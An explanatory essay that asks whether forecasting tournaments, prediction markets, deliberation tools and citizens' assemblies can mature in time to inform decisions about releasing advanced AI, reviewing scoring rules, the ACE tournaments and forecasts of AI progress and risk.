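# Can collective epistemic tools mature fast enough to inform decisions about advanced AI?

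## The tools, the decisions they might inform, and what readiness means

Collective epistemic tools are methods or software that combine the judgments of many people or AI systems into a belief or a recommendation. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets produce probabilities, citizens' assemblies produce recommendations, and deliberation software shows where a large group agrees and disagrees. Governments, companies and researchers have tried these tools on elections, epidemics, climate policy and constitutional reform. A newer question is whether they could also help with decisions about advanced AI, and whether they could be ready in time.

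The decision might be whether to allow, delay or restrict a planned AI system much stronger than any in use. The laboratory planning it, or a government with power over the laboratory, has to choose by some date. The AI company Anthropic made a choice of this kind in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches what its developers intend.

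Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that whoever makes one of these "go/no-go decisions" accepts some level of risk, whether or not they state it. Their example is a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. Anyone who has to approve such a release would want to know how likely the harm is and whether the people who would bear the risk would agree to the trade-off.

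### The three families of tool

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events and organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In the tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, questions ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The method grew out of work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and published the results in 2005. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so his study had no public winners or losers and was not yet a real contest (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

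Forecasters can also trade in a prediction market, where they buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract that would pay a dollar sells for 30 cents, the market's probability is about 30%. In a prediction poll, forecasters state their probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. Superforecasters are people whom organizers have selected for top accuracy in past tournaments. An AI forecaster is an AI system, often a language model with a search engine and other tools, that produces the probabilities itself.

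Deliberation software collects, groups or summarizes many people's views, or mediates between them, to find where they agree. Polis, an open-source program from the early 2010s, is the clearest example. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The program sorts participants into clusters by how they voted and displays the statements that win support across clusters. Language models have prompted more ambitious proposals. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series by the research group Forethought, describes "fast facilitation", in which software quickly identifies a group's main agreements and disagreements and helps it reach a decision that everyone can accept. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) argues for a more limited role, in which tools augment human deliberation rather than replace it.

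A citizens' assembly is a group of roughly 50 to 150 people, chosen by lottery to mirror the population. Its members first hear from experts and advocates, then discuss the evidence in small groups with independent facilitators, then agree on recommendations. In 2020, six committees of the UK parliament sponsored Climate Assembly UK to recommend ways of reaching net zero emissions by 2050. Political scientists class assemblies as mini-publics, along with smaller, shorter versions usually called citizens' juries. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* cites a database of 320 assemblies and juries held since 1986, kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

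### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

If an expert warns that a new model "might" help an attacker, nobody can check the warning. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. A numerical probability removes that ambiguity, provided the question also has a deadline and a clear rule for what counts as yes.

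Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is a broader measure. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over a set of questions. A lower score is better.

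Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score with a set of ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who knew how often it rains but couldn't tell which days would be wet would do best to say 30% every time. Each wet day then scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and each dry day (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the average is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. The forecaster in the example did much better, at about 0.10. (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives these figures as 0.42 and 0.19, because the original formula adds the error on "rain" to the equal error on "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2.) Calibration alone is a weak credential, because the person who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated over those ten days but gives no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

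Forecasters also can't expect to improve their score by reporting a probability they don't believe, which is why Brier proposed this scoring rule. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is a penalty for reporting anything other than p.

The same formula shows why it is hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones on rare events. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 5%. That difference could well decide whether a laboratory goes ahead, but the expected gap between their scores is only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 per question, much smaller than the variation due to luck. Identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred independent questions of that sort, and no tournament will have that many about AI catastrophes.

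### Which parts of an AI decision are questions of fact

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for turning a probability into an action. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes someone who will lose L if bad weather comes and can pay C beforehand to avoid the loss. Paying makes sense when the probability of bad weather is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, it makes sense to act on any forecast above 10%.

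Unlike the probability in this rule, the ratio is mostly not a question of fact, at least for AI. Suppose two officials agree that a new system has a 3% chance of causing some serious harm. One thinks a delay would be a hundredth as bad as the harm, and the other thinks it would be a twentieth as bad. Under the rule, the first should delay the system and the second should let it through. A better forecast won't settle their disagreement unless it moves the probability below 1% or above 5%.

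Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgments in any decision about how much risk is acceptable: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of making the system safer, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers when risk estimates are uncertain. Societies have not agreed on these judgments even for older technologies. The highest yearly probability regulators will accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country.

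Standard risk management separates the two kinds of question, at least in principle. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that an organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates likelihood and severity, compares the estimate with the criteria, and only then decides on release. Forecasting belongs with the estimates and public deliberation with the criteria. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government based on the same division, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets estimate which policies would raise it.

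AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. Testers can directly examine whether a model has crossed a threshold, since that is a question of fact. Deciding where to set the threshold is partly a value judgment, which a technical document can easily hide.

| Part of the decision | Kind of question | Can anyone score the answer? |
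|---|---|---|
| Will the model pass a named capability test by June? | Fact | Yes, in June |
| Will attackers cause a major disaster with its help within a year? | Fact | Yes, but such events are too rare to build a track record |
| How much would a six-week delay reduce that chance? | Fact | No, since only one of the two histories happens |
| How much added risk is worth the expected benefits? | Value | No |
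| How cautious should one be when experts disagree? | Value | No |
| Which restrictions would the public support? | Fact about people's values | Partly, with polls or a referendum |

Decision-makers probably care most about the third row. The weather rule works as stated only if the precaution removes the loss altogether. A delay might only lower the chance of harm, in which case it is worthwhile if the reduction in probability, multiplied by L, exceeds C. Estimating that reduction means estimating the causal effect of the delay.

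Asking forecasters for one probability "if there is a delay" and another "if there is no delay" does not reveal what effect they think the delay would have. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because they expect governments to require masks mainly where the death toll is already high. The same confusion would arise if a laboratory delayed only its most worrying models. The paper proposes asking about a policy that takes effect immediately, with all else equal, and scoring each forecaster on how well they predict the median answer of a separate group of strong forecasters. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard on a question that will never resolve, but the score measures agreement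 among good forecasters, who could all be wrong.

Distant outcomes raise a similar problem. Organizers can instead ask about near-term events that might be early signs of a catastrophe, but *Improving judgments of existential risk* warns that this helps only if the events really are precursors and point to something people can do.

Value questions have no correct answers to check against. The Institute for Government reports that supporters of citizens' assemblies think they work best on topics like assisted dying that have no technical right or wrong answer. One can still judge an assembly by whether the lottery produced a fair cross-section, whether members heard balanced evidence and understood it, and whether a second assembly drawn from the same population would have recommended much the same. Unlike a poll, which records what people think now, an assembly's report is evidence of what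 a cross-section of them would recommend after some weeks of study. The wider public, which has not done that study, may not agree with its recommendations.

### Accuracy, adoption and influence

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist who studied forecast verification, held that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain it only by influencing decisions. His paper *What is a good forecast?* (1993) separates a forecast's quality, meaning its match with what happened, from its value to the people who use it. A forecast must be used before it can have that value, so any collective epistemic tool faces three tests: its quality, whether anyone uses it, and its value to those who do.

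- Accuracy, or for deliberation quality: are the probabilities close to what happens, or does the process meet the standards above?
- Adoption: does the institution that makes the decision use the tool regularly? A single pilot does not count.
- Influence: did the decision come out differently from how it would have come out without the tool?

Accurate tools can still go unused. Karger and colleagues think forecasting tournaments have stayed marginal to policy debates partly because their questions track trends and seldom cover what a given policy would change. Secrecy is another obstacle, because forecasters can't prepare for a decision they don't know is being made. AI companies often use their strongest systems internally before any release, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this.

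Regular use does not guarantee influence either. If an agency will delay any system whose estimated risk is above 5%, a better forecast that raises the estimate from 1% to 3% is worth having but doesn't change the decision, while one that raises it from 4% to 6% does. Assemblies' recommendations may not change decisions either. Ireland's government has to give reasons when it rejects an assembly's recommendation, but it can still reject it, and when it accepts one, it may already have wanted that policy.

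Setting limits on acceptable risk in advance could tie risk estimates to decisions. Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits would help prevent companies from producing estimates and then not acting on them. They also concede that once an estimate can stop a product, the company has a reason to produce a low one. Tying estimates more closely to decisions can therefore make them less accurate, and inaccurate estimates do the most harm when they influence decisions.

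A tool is mature, for a given decision, only if it passes all three tests by the date of that decision. This standard is demanding, but an accurate forecast that arrives after a launch has no effect on the launch. An average citizens' assembly takes 17 weeks from first meeting to last, not counting the time to recruit its members, while Anthropic's delay was a minimum of six weeks. Adoption also takes time. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes these AI tools as "not a mature area" and gives the example of mRNA vaccines, whose underlying technology worked by the mid-2000s but which reached the public only in late 2020. A tool that is too late for next spring's model may still be in time for one three years away, and a track record on oil prices and elections may not carry over to AI.

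### What each kind of evidence can show

Scored forecasts are the strongest evidence of accuracy, but they cover only questions that resolve, and they don't show whether anybody used the answers. Benchmarks make it easy to compare many AI forecasters on the same questions, though they can overrate a model whose training data included the answers. Controlled experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to deliberate or not, or to use a program or not, can establish that the tool changed what people know or want. Usually no real decision depends on the result.

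Usage records and interviews are the best sources on adoption. Records show who logged in and how often. Interviews can add their reasons, but officials may credit a forecast out of politeness or by mistake, or deny its influence to avoid sharing credit. Case studies are the main evidence on influence and can follow a recommendation into law. But they can't show what would have happened in the same year without the assembly, and people write about successes more often than failures. Timing has hardly any direct evidence, only arguments that combine the evidence above with guesses about how fast AI, the tools and the institutions will each move.

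## Scored tournaments on world events

Most of the hard evidence on how well crowds forecast comes from geopolitics, and much of it from one program that US intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team found good forecasters and combined their answers cleverly. People who cite the team's results often credit the forecasters for accuracy that came from combining their answers.

### The arithmetic of pooling

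Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. If they pool their forecasts by taking the mean, they get 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.06 equals the spread of the three forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from 0.6.

This holds for any set of forecasts:

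crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the forecasts

This is because each person's error is the gap between their forecast and the mean forecast, plus the gap between the mean forecast and the outcome. Squaring that sum gives the two squared gaps and a cross term, which averages to zero across forecasters because their gaps from the mean sum to zero.

A crowd's mean therefore never scores worse than its members on average. It can easily score worse than its best member, who in this case said 0.9. Pooling doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. If all three had said 0.3, the mean would also have been 0.3. An organizer can improve the result by making individuals more accurate or by finding people who make different mistakes.

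Averages also tend to be too cautious. Suppose two analysts both start from even odds on whether a government will fall. One studies its finances and the other talks to its generals, and each finds independent evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Both report 80%, so their average is 80%. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by four twice, giving 16 to 1, or about 94%.

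Extremizing is a correction for this. It replaces the average forecast p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is a number greater than 1. For a = 2, a forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, which is what the better-informed person would have said. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) adds a cause that has nothing to do with who knows what. Someone who ought to say 98% can err upward by two points at most but downward by a great deal, so random errors pull the mean toward 50%. The median doesn't have this problem.

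Extremizing produces overconfident forecasts when forecasters rely on the same evidence. If the two analysts had only read the same newspaper article, their combined forecast should have stayed at 80% instead of rising to 94%. *Aggregating Forecasts* advises readers of several briefings to check whether each author brings a different perspective before becoming more confident than any single author.

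The formula can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. It moves a forecast toward the nearer end of the scale, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that the move should be away from the prior probability, the estimate before anyone brought evidence. Suppose a disaster has a prior probability of 10%, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise it to 30%. Combining their evidence properly gives about 62%. The formula with a = 2 gives 16%, so a group that applied it mechanically would lower its forecast even though both forecasters had found evidence of greater risk.

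Someone also has to choose the extremizing factor *a*, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* treats this extra free parameter as a reason for skepticism. Organizers can estimate *a* from the data when they have hundreds of resolved questions, but they have to guess it for unprecedented events.

### The ACE tournaments

IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, wanted better ways to get probabilities from many analysts and combine them. According to its program page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, it aimed to dramatically improve the accuracy, precision and timeliness of intelligence forecasts. Starting in September 2011, five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions the intelligence community chose. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. In four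 years the project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

The project also ran randomized experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which included 199 questions. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102, and forecasters could update their forecasts as often as they liked.

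The first year began with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648. In each year, roughly 650 to 700 of them traded in prediction markets and the rest stated probabilities directly. The participants were not representative of the public. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests, and 83% were men. They received $150 or $250 a year, regardless of their accuracy.

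The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a 45-minute training module that taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. They also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with up to 25 members in the first year and 15 in the second. After the first year they put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

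The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. They use Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Group, year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
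| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped in every period. Training helped less consistently, and in the second year its effect within a single period was statistically significant only in the middle two weeks. That result may understate the benefit of training, because some people in the untrained group had taken a different course the year before. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years.

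The superforecasters did far better than anyone else, though this part of the comparison wasn't randomized. They were more talented than the others, worked with equally good forecasters, and had a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't yet tell how well ordinary forecasters would have done with a title of their own.

Luck can't explain much of the first-year winners' success, because their scores as a group didn't slump in the second year. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in successive years was 0.65. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the participants, who were already above average in intelligence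 and political knowledge. In this group, the best single behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts.

For its official entries, the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, combined them, and extremized the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). Tetlock and colleagues report that its best algorithm had a Brier score 60% lower than the simple average of an untrained control group and 40% lower than the other research teams. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, put the lead over the four rivals at 35% to 72%. Mellers recalls in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that IARPA stopped funding the other universities after the first two seasons, so the comparison with them must rest mainly on those seasons.

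Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruitment, training, and teams or markets with gains of about 10% each. The extremizing algorithm added 35% over an unweighted average. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together, but the algorithm clearly mattered at least as much as any one thing the project did for its forecasters.

The evidence is less clear on how much the choice between a market and a poll mattered. An early analysis found that teams and markets helped about equally. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2024) later compared markets and polls, using both ordinary and elite crowds, and found that choosing people with strong records mattered more than choosing the system.

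### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

No published study has made the comparison behind ACE's most famous result, that superforecasters without access to classified information were 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts.

The claim first appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who could read intercepts. The data behind this figure remain unknown. Later writers, including members of the project, supported it with an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. The finished study can't have been Ignatius's source, because it used 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014, and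 Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler note that fewer than a fifth of them had closed when the column came out. Ignatius may have seen results from the previous year.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where analysts traded with play money. The project's best method did better, scoring 0.15 to the market's 0.23, a gap of 34.7%. But that method, "All Surveys Logit", combined forecasts from all the people who gave the project direct probabilities, who included thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. It weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and test results, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The research consultancy Arb first described the study as a test of superforecasters in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), but corrected itself after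 readers objected. Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group.

So the study compared one crowd and a sophisticated algorithm with a different crowd and a thinly traded market. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although they reported that several others performed within 2% of it.

*Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), by the founders of Arb, found that in a like-for-like comparison the amateurs' advantage was 10% and not statistically significant. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of its forecasters did notably worse. On these figures, about 25 of the 35 percentage points disappear once the methods match. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock put the project's lead over the classified market at 25% or 30% and said that superforecasters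 were beating the project's own public market by about the same margin, which would also imply that the two markets were roughly level.

That is still only a rough estimate of what aggregation contributed. The two crowds also differed in pay and motives, and analysts may have trusted secret information too much because it was secret. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask analysts for direct probability estimates and aggregate those with the same algorithm.

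It also wasn't a clean test of experts against generalists, because analysts chose which questions to trade on and may have picked some outside their specialty. Other evidence suggests the difference is small. IFP describes a project with 217 forecasting problems on infectious diseases, in which experienced forecasters did 3% better than the expert average and experts with forecasting experience did best. In one well-known case, the agencies were well ahead. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021, while users of the public forecasting site Metaculus didn't put it above 50% until mid-February.

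An agency might still get much better forecasts from the analysts it already employs by collecting and combining their probabilities differently.

### Analysts' reports against the agencies' market

Analysts normally write reports rather than trade in markets, and they seldom put numbers in those reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to score such reports as written. They took 41 well-regarded classified reports, each the work of several analysts and agencies, and drew 99 forecasts from them, such as whether two armed groups would clash by a certain date. They posted these forecasts as questions on the agencies' internal market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability that each report implied.

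The market was more accurate: its probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for the probabilities that readers took from the reports. Fresher news seems to explain at most part of this gap. The market's questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but its lead was smaller when the delay was longer. When readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for current events, the error fell only to 39 points.

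Neither source did well in absolute terms. Of the 15 events that the market rated at around 70%, only 4 happened. The reports were also hard to interpret. Stastny and Lehner had two or more readers for 83 questions, and on 22 of those the readers' interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 points.

David Mandel, a Canadian defense researcher, thought the study had mostly measured its five readers. Each reader had to give a personal forecast on the question before opening a report, and Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, doubts that anyone could then set that forecast aside. In the study's data, readers' personal forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the forecasts they attributed to the reports. Readers whose personal forecasts were less accurate also attributed less accurate forecasts to the reports, and across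 the five readers the correlation between the two sets of average scores was 0.98.

Mandel also compared the five analysts' personal forecasts with the market's, which Stastny and Lehner had not reported. Working alone, before they saw the reports, the analysts were about as accurate as the market, with an average Brier score of 0.194 (on the 0-to-1 scale) against the market's 0.188. After they read the reports, their score improved to 0.150, slightly better than the market's, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

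Lehner and Stastny replied that two forecasts of the same event will correlate even if neither influences the other. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's forecast will produce two similar lists, even though the guesses didn't affect the copying. A fairer baseline is the correlation between one reader's personal forecast and another reader's interpretation, which averaged 0.26. The correlation between a reader's own forecast and own interpretation averaged 0.43. From the difference, they estimated that personal views explained about 12% of the variation in interpretations. They also denied that a report contains a single true probability for readers to recover, and argued that if it leaves readers with a bad forecast, this is a fact about the report as people use it.

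The reply answers the charge of contamination fairly well. But individual analysts still did as well as the market, so the study is weak evidence that crowds forecast better than individuals. It is better evidence against vague wording. Mandel's proposed test would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way, with some analysts using the agencies' seven approved phrases for probability and others using numbers.

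The reports may have been more useful as explanations than as forecasts. In 37 cases readers moved their probability in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of those they became more accurate. They apparently learned from the analysis but rejected its conclusion.

### How far ahead the record reaches

Most of IARPA's questions were about events between a month and a year away, and Kokotajlo notes that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Each question also needed an outcome that someone could check on a set date. The tournaments therefore give little information about forecasts of very unlikely events, or about questions like whether a policy has "worked".

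Even within those limits, accuracy depended heavily on how close the deadline was. In the second-year scores, people with no training and no team scored 0.26 in a question's last week, about the same as the superforecasters' 0.25 in its first week. The headline results average over the whole time a question was open, including the final days, when the answer may be nearly obvious. Someone who has to decide early gets closer to first-week accuracy.

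Skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. Across all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. There is less evidence about forecasts several years ahead, and it is more discouraging. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's work, reports that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years out and much less so at five, ten or twenty. In Tetlock's earlier study of forecasts collected from 1987 to 2003, many experts did worse than chance, and simple extrapolation from past trends beat all of them. Experts who disliked ambiguity were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field.

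Those experts had no training, teams or extremizing algorithm, so their failures don't prove that the newer methods would fail too. Kokotajlo argues that the habits of good forecasters look like general truth-finding skills, since people who did well on some kinds of political question tended to do well on others. That gives some reason to expect the methods to help over longer periods, but ACE couldn't test this because the longest question in its first two years ran for 418 days. A tournament of five-year questions that opened in December 2026 would not have its full results until the end of 2031.

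## Scored forecasts of AI progress

The ACE tournaments showed that some people can forecast world politics well up to about a year ahead. Since 2022 researchers have asked similar people several sets of questions about AI, and enough of these have resolved to show that the skill carries over only partly. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were further off than AI specialists.

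### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the largest of these tests from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, just over half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions ranged from near-term benchmark scores to human extinction by 2100.

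Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, where experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another and wrote up the arguments on each side. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written reasons. For questions about the years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

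By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the AI results that occurred, as published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
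|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Benchmark scores fall on a continuous scale, so these percentages only make sense as the chance forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% on this measure over many questions. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore hardly a miss, but the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad was a bad miss. All four results came from the same few years of progress in language models, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

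The forecasters had considered how fast AI was moving. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, quotes the teams' notes. One team listed the field's record of reaching milestones sooner than expected as a reason for short timelines. Another wrote that its members disagreed mainly over whether to project from the previous year or two or take "the long view", in which people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years. Taking the long view led to poor forecasts on these four questions.

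### Accuracy on everything else

Superforecasters did poorly on AI questions, but they weren't worse forecasters overall. Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Climate technology probably helps explain the tie. Both groups expected too much of it, but superforecasters were less wrong because of the same caution that had hurt their accuracy on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

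Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two algorithms that use no knowledge of the subject, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain of the kind that pooling usually brings. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

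That comparison makes the algorithms look somewhat better than they are. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Nuño Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that predicting no change scores well until something changes. Suppose the true chance of a terrible pandemic is 2% a year. Someone who says 0% every year will have a better record than someone who says 2% until the pandemic comes, which will often take decades. Even then, their Brier scores would be almost the same.

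### Whether a good record shows whom to trust on long-run risk

The tournament mainly concerned long-run risk, on which the two groups disagreed widely. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, Hadshar reports 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Anyone deciding whether to allow a much stronger AI system would want to know which group to believe, and an obvious way to choose is to compare their accuracy on the questions that have already resolved.

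The tournament's results do not support this approach. The institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their views on each of the various risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This was a weak test, because the accuracy scores rest on a few dozen questions, most of them not about AI, and luck could easily hide a modest relationship. A deeper problem is that people who disagree about 2100 may make the same predictions for 2025, in which case the 2025 results can't show which of them is right about 2100. The full tournament report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run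 indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) draws a less charitable conclusion from a similar pattern. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term, and the paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when a wrong answer was less likely to embarrass them. That may be true, but someone who believes that AI is fairly harmless until it passes some level of ability, and very dangerous afterwards, would make the same forecasts in good faith.

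The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are at best partial evidence that they also underestimate AI risk. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labor, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' estimate, which came from only about two dozen people, rose from 2% to 6%. So even superforecasters who accepted much shorter timelines would have given an estimate one sixth as high as the experts'. The remaining disagreement is about what such AI would do to people and whether people could stop it, and scores on MATH and MMLU are not evidence about either question.

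Reciprocal scores seem to support lower risk estimates. Among both superforecasters and experts, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, but that group was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small circle of people who often discuss forecasts with each other. Their higher scores may therefore reflect how well they know each other.

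The choice of forecasters also matters. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group to which Sempere belongs, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had given about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The definitions differ, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts, but those differences seem too small to explain a thirtyfold gap. Both groups had strong records, so an official consulting forecasters with proven accuracy could have received either answer.

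Four months of argument didn't bring the experts and superforecasters into agreement. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, in which feedback could take more than a week to arrive and teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. According to one comment, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. According to the report, as quoted in another comment, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk. The experts who stayed may therefore not have been typical of their fields.

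The very small probabilities may also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in X") rather than as a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still turn 3% into 0.3%.

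A better approach is to look for near-term questions on which the two sides disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a later project with 22 people. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. A good record on those questions would be much more informative than one on hydrogen prices.

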